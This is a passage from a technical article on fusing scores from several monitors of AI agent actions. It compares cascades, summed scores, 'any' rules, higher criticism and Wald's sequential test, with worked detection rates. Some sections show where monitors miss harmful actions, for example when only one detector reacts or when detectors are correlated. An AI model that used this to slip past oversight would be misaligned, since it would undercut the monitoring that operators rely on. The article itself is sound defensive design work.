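The weights don't have to be exact. Giving both detectors the same weight per standard deviation yields a d' of 2.12 and catches 42%. Including a useless detector does more damage. Giving a detector with a d' of 0 the same weight as the reviewer would cut detection from 37% to 18%, because that detector would add only noise.

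Operators don't usually know the averages and covariances, so they estimate the weights from labelled cases, most often with logistic regression. It models the log odds that a case is an event as a weighted sum of the scores:

log odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

The fitting algorithm chooses the coefficients b₀ to bₙ that make the actual labels most probable. By Bayes' theorem, the log odds equal the log likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends only on prevalence. So b₁ to bₙ estimate the weights in the log likelihood ratio, and b₀ absorbs the prevalence in the training data. An operator can therefore train on one event for every ten harmless cases, even if only one case in a million is an event in practice, and then set the threshold on a fresh sample of harmless cases. Logistic regression works as long as the log likelihood ratio is roughly linear in the scores, even if the scores aren't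 Gaussian.

### When detectors give only yes or no

Some detectors output a verdict without a score, such as a rule that either matches a command or doesn't. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out how to combine verdicts from sensors used in surveillance and communications. The Chair–Varshney rule adds up the logarithms of the verdicts' likelihood ratios and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. A detector with detection rate D and false-positive rate F contributes ln(D/F) if it flags and ln((1 − D)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't.

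In the cascade example, stage 1 flagged 84% of harmful actions and 50% of harmless ones. A flag from stage 1 therefore adds only 0.52, while a clear verdict subtracts 1.14. Stage 2 flagged 64% and 5%, so its flag adds 2.55 and its clear verdict subtracts 0.97. A loose detector provides its best evidence when it clears a case, and a strict one when it flags a case. If both detectors read every action, the four possible outcomes are:

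| Verdicts | Share of harmless actions | Share of harmful actions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 2.5% | 54% | 3.07 |
| Only stage 2 flags | 2.5% | 10% | 1.41 |
| Only stage 1 flags | 47.5% | 30% | −0.45 |
| Neither flags | 47.5% | 6% | −2.11 |

The cascade raises an alarm only for the first row. No rule that uses only these verdicts catches more at a false-positive rate of 2.5%. A combined detector can therefore beat this cascade only by using the scores behind the verdicts or by setting the two thresholds differently. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that the Chair–Varshney rule is optimal only for the information that remains in the verdicts.

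The rule also assumes conditional independence. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, give a method that doesn't need this assumption. With n detectors there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of verdicts. The method counts how often each pattern occurs among labelled events and among harmless cases, then sorts the patterns by likelihood ratio. It flags patterns from the highest ratio down until it reaches the allowed false-positive rate. If flagging every case with the last pattern would exceed that rate, the method flags a random share of them. The resulting ROC curve is the best possible for those verdicts, provided the frequencies are right. With five detectors, sorting reduces the number of yes-or-no rules to consider from more than four billion to at most 33.

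Barreno and colleagues prove that if detectors are conditionally independent and each does better than chance, this best set always includes the rule that flags when all detectors flag and the rule that flags when any does. Without independence, the best set may include neither rule. In one of their examples, detector A flags 70% of events and 20% of harmless cases, and detector B flags 42.5% and 40%. Requiring both to flag catches 32.5% of events at a false-positive rate of 10%. Requiring A to flag and B not to flag catches 37.5% at the same rate, because among the cases A has flagged, a flag from B makes an event slightly less likely, even though B is slightly better than chance on its own. In another example, the best rule at a false-positive rate of 20% flags cases when both detectors flag or both clear them, which a weighted sum of their verdicts can't express.

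In tests with five classifiers on four public data sets, the combined ROC curve lay above the curves of all the individual classifiers on test data. However, the number of patterns doubles with each added classifier. With 20 classifiers the computation finished within a minute, but at the same pace 40 would take almost a year and a half. A shortage of labelled events would probably limit most operators of AI monitors much sooner. Ten detectors have 1,024 possible patterns, and the 52 labelled events that Anthropic had for overeager actions can cover at most 52 of them. The method gives a nearly infinite ratio to any pattern seen among events but never among harmless cases, so a single odd event can put its pattern at the top of the list.

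### What is lost with a single bit

When the detectors are identical and independent, every flag has the same weight, so the best rule counts the flags and raises an alarm if there are at least k. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, give this as a special case of the weighted sum. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* applies signal detection theory to group decisions and concludes that majority voting is often worse than setting k, the quorum, with both false alarms and missed signals in mind.

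Suppose five independent monitors each have a d' of 1 and flag 10% of harmless actions and 39% of harmful ones. Requiring at least two flags gives a false-positive rate of 8% and a detection rate of 64%. Requiring at least three gives 0.9% and 30%. If the operator added the five scores instead, the combined d' would be 2.24, and detection at the same false-positive rates would rise to 80% and 44%. With the false-positive rate held at 0.9%, changing both the shared threshold and the number of flags required doesn't raise detection noticeably above 30%, because counting flags discards the difference between a score just below the threshold and a very low one.

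For very weak signals and many detectors, this loss has a simple formula. Put each detector's threshold at the harmless average, so that it flags half of the harmless cases. If the event raises the score by a small amount d', the chance of a flag rises from 0.5 to about 0.5 + d'/√(2π), because the bell curve has a height of 1/√(2π) at its centre. A verdict with a 50% chance of being a flag has a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing the rise by this standard deviation gives

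d' of one verdict = √(2/π) × d', or about 0.80 × d'

By the square-root law, the number of detectors needed to reach a given combined d' is inversely proportional to the square of each detector's d'. Verdicts are therefore 2/π, or about 64%, as efficient as scores, which means it takes about 1.57 times as many verdicts to reach the same combined d'. With 100 detectors that each have a d' of 0.2, adding scores catches 37% of events at an overall false-positive rate of 1%, while counting flags catches 23%.

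Detectors that have to work as alarms on their own use much higher thresholds than this. For a weak signal, the same calculation then gives a larger loss:

| False-positive rate of each detector | Efficiency of verdicts | Verdicts needed to replace 100 scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 10% | 34% | 292 |
| 5% | 22% | 447 |
| 1% | 7% | about 1,400 |

An operator who wants to count flags from many weak detectors should therefore set each one far looser than a standalone alarm.

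These figures don't apply to stronger signals or small groups of detectors. The five monitors above, with a d' of 1 and a false-positive rate of 10% each, keep about 69% of the efficiency when the operator requires three flags. A detector used alone loses nothing, because its score has to pass a threshold anyway. The loss also depends on the shape of the noise. If scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution, counting scores above the centre detects very weak signals better than any other rule, including adding the raw scores. *On the Performance Degradation from One-Bit Quantized Detection* (1995) examines more general cases and derives a lower limit on the relative efficiency of a well-chosen one-bit detector.

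Sensor networks often accept the loss from one-bit reports because they save battery power and bandwidth. Abdelkader and colleagues describe reports of a few bits as a compromise. For weak Gaussian signals, four well-placed grades (two bits) retain about 88% of the full score's efficiency, and eight (three bits) retain about 97%. AI monitors rarely have this constraint, since storing a score uses almost no resources compared with running a model. Even a language model that answers with one word assigns that word a probability, which an operator with access to it can use as a score.

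### Common failures and their remedies

The weights are often the least reliable part of a combined detector, because operators have plenty of harmless cases and few confirmed events. Suppose 20 independent detectors each have a d' of 0.3. With ideal weights, their combined d' is 1.34, which catches 16% of events at a false-positive rate of 1%. Now suppose the operator estimates the weights from 20 events and knows everything else exactly. The standard error of each estimate is 0.22, nearly as large as the true value of 0.3. The combined d' falls to about 1.08, which catches about 11% of events at the same false-positive rate. With 200 events, the combined detector catches about 15%.

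The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty during fitting to keep weights small unless the data clearly support larger ones. Using fewer detectors also helps, as does weighting them equally, which would be ideal in this example because they are equally good. When the detectors give verdicts, the equivalent of equal weighting is to count flags. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) compares several rules for cases where the operator doesn't know the detection rate, a problem much like that of an AI monitor. It notes that the counting rule is popular because it needs no knowledge of the system. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* instead estimates each detector's error rates by treating the combined decision of the others as the right answer. This method needs no labels, but it can't reveal an error that most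 of the detectors share.

Adding raw scores works badly when detectors use different scales. In the example with the command monitor and the reviewer, the first scores up to 100 and the second only up to 1, so the reviewer barely affects the sum. At a false-positive rate of 1%, adding the raw scores would raise detection from 9.2% for the command monitor alone to only 9.6%, while the right weights would raise it to 46%. Operators can avoid this problem by measuring each score in standard deviations from its average on harmless cases. If a score isn't linearly related to the evidence, for example because a language model gives nearly everything either 10 or 90, they can use labelled cases to convert each range of scores into a log likelihood ratio. They have to redo this whenever a detector changes, since a new version may use the same scale differently.

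Double-counting evidence is a harder mistake to notice. Suppose the three monitors in the first example were copies of one another and all scored the script at 49. Adding their log likelihood ratios gives 4.2, which is above the threshold of 2.53, but the three identical scores provide only as much evidence as one, which is 1.4. With that threshold, the detector would flag 9% of harmless actions instead of 1%. Partial overlap between monitors causes a smaller version of the same problem, and monitors that use the same language model with different prompts are likely to overlap.

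Setting the threshold on real harmless cases brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Logistic regression fits the weights together, so it can divide one detector's weight among its near-copies. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection* extends the Chair–Varshney rule with terms for correlations among two or more detectors. Ten detectors would need 1,013 such terms for events and as many for harmless cases, so the method is practical only for small groups.

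A combined detector can also merge overlapping detectors first, then combine the results. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) does this to check whether the person using a phone is its owner. The system merges the classifiers for each kind of evidence (writing style, app use, web browsing and location) into one verdict, then combines the four verdicts with the Chair–Varshney rule. This keeps a large number of writing-style classifiers from outweighing the location data, but it also reduces each kind of evidence to one bit.

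The last problem is that a combined detector uses more computation than a cascade because it runs every component on every case. Using the earlier figures of 1 unit for the command monitor and 20 for the reviewer, it needs 21 units per action, compared with about 11 for the cascade. Running the components in parallel limits the delay to that of the slowest one, but it doesn't reduce the computation. Activation probes add little computation because they reuse calculations that the monitored model makes anyway. Dropping the reviewer would save 20 of the 21 units, but detection at a false-positive rate of 1% would fall from 46% to 9%. An operator who can't run the reviewer on every action has to choose which actions it reads, and the command monitor's score is the obvious basis for that choice.

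## The two designs at the same false-alarm rate

Combining detectors changes the overall false-positive rate, so a fair comparison requires resetting the thresholds. If two independent monitors each flag 1% of harmless actions, requiring both flags gives an overall rate of 0.01%, while accepting either flag gives 1.99%. The "both" rule would catch far fewer harmful actions, but mostly because it operates at a false-positive rate about 200 times lower. In the comparisons below, each rule's thresholds are set so that its overall false-positive rate is 1%.

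### Four rules for the same detectors

The earlier monitors for commands and code each have a d' of 1 (harmless scores average 30, with a standard deviation of 10), and we assume their errors are independent.

| Rule | Alarm if | Working | Harmful actions caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor | its score exceeds 53.3 | Φ(1 − 2.33) | 9% |
| All must flag | both scores exceed 42.8 | Φ(1 − 1.28)² = 0.39² | 15% |
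| Any may flag | either score exceeds 55.7 | 1 − (1 − Φ(1 − 2.57))² = 1 − 0.942² | 11% |
| Sum of scores | the total exceeds 92.9 | Φ(√2 − 2.33) | 18% |

"All must flag" is a threshold cascade whose stages have equal thresholds. Each monitor can flag 10% of harmless actions, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a combined false-alarm rate of 1%. Equal thresholds are best when the detectors are equally good and independent. Letting one monitor flag 20% of harmless actions and the other 5% would catch 14.6% instead of 15.1%. Under "any may flag", each monitor can flag only about 0.5% of harmless actions, because the combined false-alarm rate is nearly the sum of the individual rates.

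The rules give different results for some actions. The sum and the cascade both flag an action that scores 47 on each monitor, for a total of 94, but "any" does not, because neither score is high enough alone. Only "any" flags an action that scores 60 and 28. The cascade clears it because of the 28, and the total of 88 is too low for the sum.

With two detectors, the cascade's detection rate is only three percentage points below the sum's, but the gap widens as detectors are added. With nine independent detectors, each with a d' of 1, and an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, summing the scores catches 75% of events. The cascade, which requires all nine to flag, catches 37%. An alarm on any single flag catches 16%, and one detector alone catches 9%. For the cascade to have a false-alarm rate of 1%, each stage must flag 60% of harmless cases (0.6⁹ ≈ 0.01), which puts its threshold slightly below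 the harmless average. Each stage then catches 89.5% of events, so all nine together catch 37% (0.895⁹ ≈ 0.37). Summing the scores of just four detectors would catch as many. Raising an alarm when at least five of the nine flag catches about 55%.

### When only one detector sees the event

The sum does well here because every event raises all nine scores. It does badly when an event raises just one, as in the earlier example with three monitors. If that score rises by three standard deviations, and the operator doesn't know in advance which one it will be, the sum has a combined d' of 3/√9, or 1, and catches only 9% of these events.

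The "any" rule catches 48%, because its only disadvantage is a higher threshold, 3.06 standard deviations above the harmless average instead of 2.33. The cascade catches only about 2%. The affected detector almost always flags, but the other eight must all flag too, and each does so only 60% of the time, as it would for a harmless case (0.6⁸ ≈ 2%).

Between these extremes, an event might raise a few of the scores. The next table holds the total evidence constant, so an operator who knew which detectors to read would catch 75% of events in every row.

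| Detectors affected (of nine) | Rise in each (standard deviations) | All must flag | Any may flag | Sum of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2% | 48% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3% | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4% | 26% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 37% | 16% | 75% |

The sum starts to outperform "any" when about three detectors are affected. The cascade is never the best of the three, and it performs very poorly unless the event affects nearly every detector. This is a problem for cascades built from specialized monitors. A network traffic monitor isn't designed to flag a harmful edit to a file, so requiring it to flag the event mostly causes missed detections.

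An operator who doesn't know whether events will be spread or concentrated can run the sum and "any" rules side by side. With each set to a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the overall rate is at most 1%. Together they catch at least 66% of the events that raise all nine scores and at least 40% of those that raise only one. These minimums are eight or nine percentage points below what the better single rule catches for each kind of event, but choosing the wrong single rule would lower detection by 39 points or more.

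The same question applies to activation probes within a single text, because a model's activations may show signs of misuse at only a few words. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) built probes as small logical rules over a language model's internal features. They recorded whether each feature fired at the last token (a word or part of a word), anywhere in the text, or at least twice. They note that useful signals can appear before the last token and that averaging over tokens can obscure them. In the rules their method selected, 61% of the features used one of the whole-text measures.

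### False alarms from many monitors

Operators can end up with "any may flag" without choosing it, when a team adds a monitor for each new kind of misuse and each monitor can raise an alarm by itself. Even if each monitor has a false-positive rate of only 0.01%, 1,000 independent monitors will together raise at least one false alarm on 9.5% of harmless cases (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The rate is lower if the monitors tend to flag the same harmless cases, and it is 10% if no two monitors ever flag the same one.

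Running that many monitors is already practical. In a stress test, Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of their probes at once, and the language model kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. The test measured speed, and its probes were not strict alarms. Probes of this kind averaged 80.5% accuracy on 24 tasks. Even if each had a false-positive rate of only 1%, 1,000 independent probes would together flag more than 99.99% of harmless cases.

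Holding the overall rate at 1% means allowing each of the 1,000 monitors only 0.001%. This equal split, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall rate at or below 1% however the monitors' errors are related. The threshold rises to 4.26 standard deviations. An event that raises one score by three standard deviations is then caught 11% of the time, compared with 48% with nine monitors and 75% with one. But the threshold rises slowly as monitors are added, so "any" remains a reasonable rule for events that one monitor detects very clearly.

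### Higher criticism

If an event raises a few dozen of the 1,000 scores slightly, it may be too weak for "any" and too diluted for the sum. Statisticians call this a sparse signal. In his 1976 class notes, John Tukey told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 significance tests and was proud that 11 of them came out significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested judging the whole set of tests by this comparison and called the idea higher criticism. For n monitors that each flag a share α of harmless cases, the statistic is

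HC(α) = √n × (share of monitors that flag − α) / √(α(1 − α))

With 250 monitors at α = 5%, Tukey's higher-criticism statistic is −0.4 for 11 flags and 2.2 for 20 flags. Tukey treated values of about 2 or more as a sign that a signal was present.

Donoho and Jin (2004) extended this in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* by computing the statistic at every α up to some limit and taking the largest value. The operator then doesn't have to decide in advance how strict the individual monitors should be.

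They tested it on a deliberately hard problem. There are n independent scores, and in an event a share n^(−β) of them rises by √(2r ln n) standard deviations. A larger β means fewer affected scores, and a larger r means a stronger effect on each. As n grows, the problem becomes either solvable with almost no errors or impossible, depending on whether r is above this boundary:

r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

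r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Below the boundary, even the likelihood-ratio test fails, although it uses the exact number of scores that rise and the exact size of the rise. Above it, higher criticism succeeds without either piece of information. The largest single score, which "any" uses, matches higher criticism only when β is at least 3/4. Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values, fails throughout this range. In a set of a million scores, β = 1/2 corresponds to 1,000 affected scores and β = 3/4 to about 32.

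Donoho and Jin simulated a case with a million scores, 1,000 of which rose by 2.04 standard deviations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the "any" rule would catch about 17% of such events and the sum about 39%. A third option counts the scores above 4.07 standard deviations. Chance alone produces about 23, and an event adds about 21. An alarm at 36 or more would catch about 90% of events.

The best threshold for counting high scores is twice the size of the effect, a result Donoho and Jin call surprising. In this example, the effect is 2.04 standard deviations. About 500 of the affected scores lie above that level, but so do nearly 21,000 of the others, and the excess is only 3.4 times the chance variation. With the threshold at 4.07 standard deviations, the excess is 4.3 times the chance variation. When the effect on each score is stronger (r above 1/4), the best threshold is near the highest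 values that noise produces.

Higher criticism has to search for this point, so it needs a higher threshold than a count at the right place. In the original version, the smallest p-value can also make the statistic very large by chance, which is a problem at strict false-positive rates. At a rate of 1%, that p-value alone would push the threshold to about 10. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend leaving out p-values below 1/n. By their approximation, the threshold in this example is then about 4.3, so higher criticism would probably catch at least half of the events, which is still better than the sum.

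It is less clear how much this helps an operator with ten monitors, or even a thousand. The boundary describes what happens as n grows without limit, and Donoho and Jin leave open whether it describes small samples well. Convergence can be very slow. In one weak-signal example on the solvable side of the boundary (r = 0.05, β = 1/2), the expected value of the statistic is 2.3 even with ten billion scores, while noise alone typically reaches 2.5. The operator also needs accurate false-positive rates far into the tail. About one harmless score in 43,000 exceeds 4.07 standard deviations, so checking that rate takes hundreds of thousands of harmless cases per monitor. An alarm from higher criticism also indicates only that some scores are raised, not which ones.

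### Correlated detectors

All these figures assume independent errors. *Correlation* here means that among cases of the same kind, harmless or harmful, one detector's score tends to be high when the other's is. If every pair of n detectors has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ instead of n, so

combined d' = d' × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If two detectors each have a d' of 1 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the sum of the scores averages 2 for events and has a standard deviation of √3.6, or 1.90. The combined d' is 1.05, hardly better than that of one detector. The sum catches 10% of events at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 18% if the two were independent.

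| Correlation | d' of two detectors | d' of nine | Limit for any number | Events caught by nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.00 | none | 75% |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.86 | 2.24 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 11% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 more than halves the share of signals the nine detectors catch. The shared part of the noise doesn't average out, so the combined d' can't exceed a single detector's d' divided by √ρ, however many detectors the operator adds. Correlation doesn't give the cascade an advantage either. If the detectors were perfect copies of one another, all four rules would catch the same 9%.

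Shared noise can help when the detectors differ in how much they respond to events. Suppose a second score measures only how unusual a coding project is. It has a d' of 0, but its correlation with the command monitor is 0.8 because unusual projects produce odd-looking commands. Adding the two scores would reduce detection from 9% to 4%. The best weights subtract 0.8 times the second score from the first, which removes much of the noise and none of the signal. The combined d' is 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or 1.67, and detection rises to 25%. A rule that only counts flags towards an alarm can't use the second score this way, but logistic regression can find the negative weight if it has enough labelled cases.

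### The comparison at equal cost

So far the cascade has done worse than the sum or the "any" rule in every comparison between independent detectors. Those comparisons let every rule run all its detectors on every case, but the reason to build a cascade is to avoid doing so. In the two-monitor example, the cascade runs its second monitor on only a tenth of harmless actions. It catches 15% with an average of 1.1 monitor runs per harmless action, whereas the sum catches 18% with 2. The cascade therefore gets two-thirds of the sum's improvement over a single monitor with a tenth of the extra runs.

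The choice is harder when the second detector is much more expensive. The language-model reviewer has a d' of 2 and costs 20 units per run. The table gives detection rates at an overall false-positive rate of 1%, still assuming independent errors and rare events.

| Design | Cost per action | Harmful actions caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command monitor alone | 1 | 9% |
| Sum of command, code and network monitors | 3 | 28% |
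| Cascade, reviewer reads 10% of harmless actions | 3 | 30% |
| Cascade, reviewer reads 25% | 6 | 38% |
| Cascade, reviewer reads 50% | 11 | 40% |
| Reviewer alone | 20 | 37% |
| Sum of command monitor and reviewer | 21 | 46% |

At 6 units per action, the cascade performs as well as running the reviewer alone on every action. Summing both scores catches the most, but the last six percentage points take another 10 units per action. At 3 units, a cascade and the summed scores of three lightweight monitors perform nearly equally well.

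The tie depends on the three monitors making independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, their sum would catch only 14%. If the operator could find six independent monitors at 1 unit each, their sum would catch 55%, well above any cascade in the table. When both designs use the same number of units, the result depends on whether extra 1-unit monitors add new evidence or repeat what the existing ones provide.

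### Experiments with listeners

Psychologists have tested whether people combine evidence by summing it or by making separate decisions. In 1959 experiments described in *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, Swets, Shipley and colleagues played listeners short tones in white noise, repeating each tone several times. When the noise differed between presentations, detectability grew as the square root of the number of presentations, as the theory predicts for summed evidence.

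They also repeated the tones with the same noise each time. Repetition then averages out only the noise inside the listener, so they could estimate its size. It was about equal to the external noise. If the two have the same variance, repeated presentations have a correlation of 0.5. Even unlimited repetition could then raise d' by a factor of only 1.41, by the formula above.

A later experiment compared the two ways of combining evidence more directly. Swets and Birdsall (1967), in *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, trained three high-school students to answer yes or no to a single observation, and three others to rate how likely a tone was on a four-point scale. All six then heard trials with six observations, in which the tone was present either every time or not at all, and gave an updated answer after each observation.

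| Training | d' after one observation | d' after six | Square-root prediction for six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 1.19 | 2.34 | 2.91 |
| Rating | 1.07 | 2.92 | 2.62 |

The students trained on ratings improved as fast as summing predicts, but those trained on yes-or-no answers fell short. The yes-or-no group reached 65% of the predicted efficiency, measured by the square of d'. That is close to the 64% for counting verdicts on weak signals, although with only three listeners the match may be due to chance.

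Swets and Birdsall could rule out the "any" rule for the yes-or-no group. These students had a false-alarm rate of about 16% on a single observation, so saying yes if any of six observations seemed positive would have raised it to 65%. Instead, two students' rates fell over the six observations and the third's stayed about the same. The "any" rule also predicted a d' of only 2.10.

Six students are a small sample. The rating group did better than summing independent observations should allow, so its d' after one observation was probably an underestimate. Swets and Birdsall found the same difference between the groups when they repeated the experiment, so the effect of training is more credible than the exact figures.

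In Halpern and Ulehla's *The effect of multiple responses and certainty estimates*, people judged the tilt of visual patterns, and the summing model generally overestimated how much extra observations helped them. Halpern and Ulehla suggest that one reason is redundancy between the observations in a trial, which is again an effect of correlation.

### Seismic arrays

Seismologists face a similar design choice with AI detectors. An array is a group of seismometers placed across a small area. A weak earthquake or a distant underground explosion may barely stand out from the noise at any one of them. Because the same wave passes every sensor, the signal is spread across the array, and the theory favours combining the recordings before making a decision. *An End-to-End Earthquake Detection Method for Joint Phase Picking and Association* (2021) makes this argument for events too weak for any single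 station to detect, although it also notes that traditional array methods have disadvantages.

In a 2026 study, Andreas Köhler and colleagues at NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation, compared three ways of applying a neural network to arrays, using 30 years of recordings. One network processed each station separately, and the researchers combined its results afterwards. Another processed a "beam", made by shifting each recording to allow for the wave's travel time and then adding them all together. A third received all the recordings at once and learned how to combine them. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the beam gave the most accurate detection, followed by the network that learned its own combination and then by separate processing.

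This ranking agrees with the theory. The beam ranked above the learned combination; it lines up the recordings using the known physics of waves, while the network had to learn how to do this from examples. The network's training data covered a limited region, and it detected one type of wave, the S wave, poorly outside it. Training on more varied data might narrow the gap. Eos gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the size of the beam's advantage is unclear. The researchers recommend the learned combination for real-time monitoring because it needed the least computation, and the slower methods, including separate processing, when time allows.

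The benefit of joint processing depends on how noisy the data are. *Evaluating Multi-station Phase Picking Algorithm Phase Neural Operator (PhaseNO)* (2025) tested one seismic model on recordings from a single station and then added stations, up to nine. On a data set with clean recordings, using one station instead of all of them reduced recall by only 3 to 4 percent. Joint processing helped mainly on noisy data, where the signal at each station is weak.

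A better detector can also matter more than a better way of combining. Myklebust and Köhler (2024), in *Deep learning models for regional phase detection on seismic stations*, applied a neural network to a single station of the ARCES array in northern Norway for four days, and it outperformed the array's older, existing detector. The test was short, but it suggests that when a new combined detector outperforms an old single one, some of the improvement may come from the newer detection method rather than the combination. Köhler, Dando and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing deep learning for seismic array processing pipelines*, describe the three designs as variants of one network, PhaseNet, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

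## Cascades that keep the earlier scores

In a plain cascade, stage 1's score decides only whether stage 2 runs, so the cascade then treats an action that barely passed stage 1 the same as one that passed with a very high score. A cascade can keep the earlier scores by having each stage that runs add its evidence to a running total. The operator then sets the alarm threshold on the total instead of on the last stage's score. This design still saves computation because it clears actions with a low total before the later stages run.

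Suppose the command monitor again passes every action that scores above 30 to the language-model reviewer, whose scores average 0.2 for harmless actions and 0.4 for harmful ones. For an overall false-positive rate of 1%, a plain cascade raises an alarm if the reviewer's score is above 0.405. With a running total, the alarm threshold is a combined log likelihood ratio of about 2.6. The two designs disagree about these actions:

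| Action | Command score | Reviewer score | Plain cascade | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log deletion | 52 | 0.36 | Clears it | 1.7 + 1.2 = 2.9, alarm |
| File download | 31 | 0.41 | Alarm | −0.4 + 2.2 = 1.8, clears it |

A harmful action is about 18 times as likely as a harmless one to get the deletion's two scores, but only about 6 times as likely to get the download's. The plain cascade flags the download because it ignores how suspicious the command monitor rated the deletion.

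The next table compares the two designs at an overall false-positive rate of 1%, assuming independent errors and the same costs as before (1 unit for the command monitor and 20 for the reviewer).

| Harmless actions the reviewer reads | Cost per action | Caught by plain cascade | Caught by running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 6 | 38% | 40% |
| 50% | 11 | 40% | 45% |
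| 100% | 21 | 37% | 46% |

When the reviewer reads half of the harmless actions, the running total catches almost as many events as the full combined detector at about half the cost. When the reviewer reads only 10% of them, keeping the command score hardly helps. All the escalated actions then have command scores above 42.8, so their scores differ less, and 61% of harmful actions never reach the reviewer.

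A running total can't recover actions that the cascade clears before the reviewer runs. Suppose an action scores 41 for commands and the reviewer would have given it 0.5. Its combined log likelihood ratio would be 4.6, which would multiply the prior odds of an event by about 100. But at the 10% setting, the cascade clears the action before the reviewer scores it.

### Wald's sequential test

The theory of running totals comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on quality control in manufacturing. An inspector who tests items from a batch one at a time can often stop early because the first few are clearly good or clearly bad. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) formalized this idea as the sequential probability ratio test, which adds each observation's log likelihood ratio to a total. The test raises an alarm if the total reaches an upper boundary, clears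 the case if it falls to a lower boundary, and otherwise takes another observation.

With f as the false-positive rate the operator wants and m as the miss rate, the boundaries are approximately

upper boundary = ln((1 − m)/f)

lower boundary = ln(m/(1 − f))

Every sequence of observations that ends in an alarm has a likelihood ratio at or slightly above the upper boundary, A, so together these sequences are about A times as probable for events as for harmless cases. Their total probability is 1 − m for events and f for harmless cases, which gives A = (1 − m)/f. The same argument for sequences that end in a clearance gives the lower boundary. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions or on how many observations the test takes.

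For example, suppose an operator has many small checks for a code change. Each has a d' of 0.5, and their errors are independent. The operator accepts 1% false alarms and 20% misses. The upper boundary is then ln(0.80/0.01) = 4.38, and the lower boundary is ln(0.20/0.99) = −1.60.

A check with a score x standard deviations above the harmless average adds 0.5x − 0.125 to the total. This averages −0.125 for harmless changes and +0.125 for harmful ones, so a single check moves the total only a little in the right direction and often moves it in the wrong one. The average number of checks is the average total at the end divided by the average contribution of one check:

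| | Harmless change | Harmful change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ends at the upper boundary (4.38) | 1% | 80% |
| Ends at the lower boundary (−1.60) | 99% | 20% |
| Average total at the end | −1.54 | 3.19 |
| Average contribution of one check | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Average number of checks | 12.3 | 25.5 |

A fixed test, which always runs the same number of checks, needs a combined d' of 2.33 + 0.84 = 3.17 for the same error rates. By the square-root law, that takes (3.17/0.5)², or about 40 checks. The sequential test averages about 12 checks for a harmless change and 26 for a harmful one. If harmful changes are rare, it runs about 31% as many checks as the fixed test on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether the event is present or absent.

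The total moves in jumps, so it usually ends slightly beyond a boundary. If we account for this with a standard correction, the actual error rates in the example are about 0.8% and 15%, and the averages are about 15 and 30 checks. Moving the boundaries slightly closer together returns the error rates to their intended values and the averages to roughly those in the table. The number of checks varies a lot between cases, and some take more than 40.

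The operator has to assume a signal strength in advance. If a harmful change raises each score by only 0.25 standard deviations instead of the assumed 0.5, each check adds zero to the total on average, so the total fluctuates randomly until it reaches a boundary. The sequential test then catches about 27% of such changes after an average of 28 checks, while the fixed test would catch about 23% with 40 checks. The sequential test therefore does no worse when the signal is weaker than expected, though both tests miss most of these changes.

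Correlated checks cause more trouble, because a sequential test double-counts shared evidence just as a combined detector does. In the extreme case, all the checks are copies of one another, so each adds the same amount and the total moves steadily to one boundary. The 40% of harmless changes that score at least a quarter of a standard deviation above average would then all end in an alarm.

### Soft cascades and WaldBoost

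Face detectors were an early test of running totals in classifiers because they use hundreds of simple features. In the Viola-Jones detector, each stage starts its own sum from zero.

Bourdev and Brandt (2005) removed the separate stages in *Robust Object Detection via Soft Cascade*. A soft cascade is one large detector whose final score is a weighted sum of all its features. It computes the features in order and, after each one, rejects the image window if the partial sum is below a threshold. A window with strong early evidence can therefore survive more unfavourable features than one that has been borderline throughout. The operator can also recalibrate the detector for a different speed or detection rate.

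The difficult part is choosing the rejection thresholds. *WaldBoost* (Šochman and Matas, 2005) bases them on Wald's test. Image features overlap, so WaldBoost can't simply add their log likelihood ratios. Instead, it uses training examples to estimate how probable each value of the running score is for faces and for background, and takes the ratio of the two probabilities.

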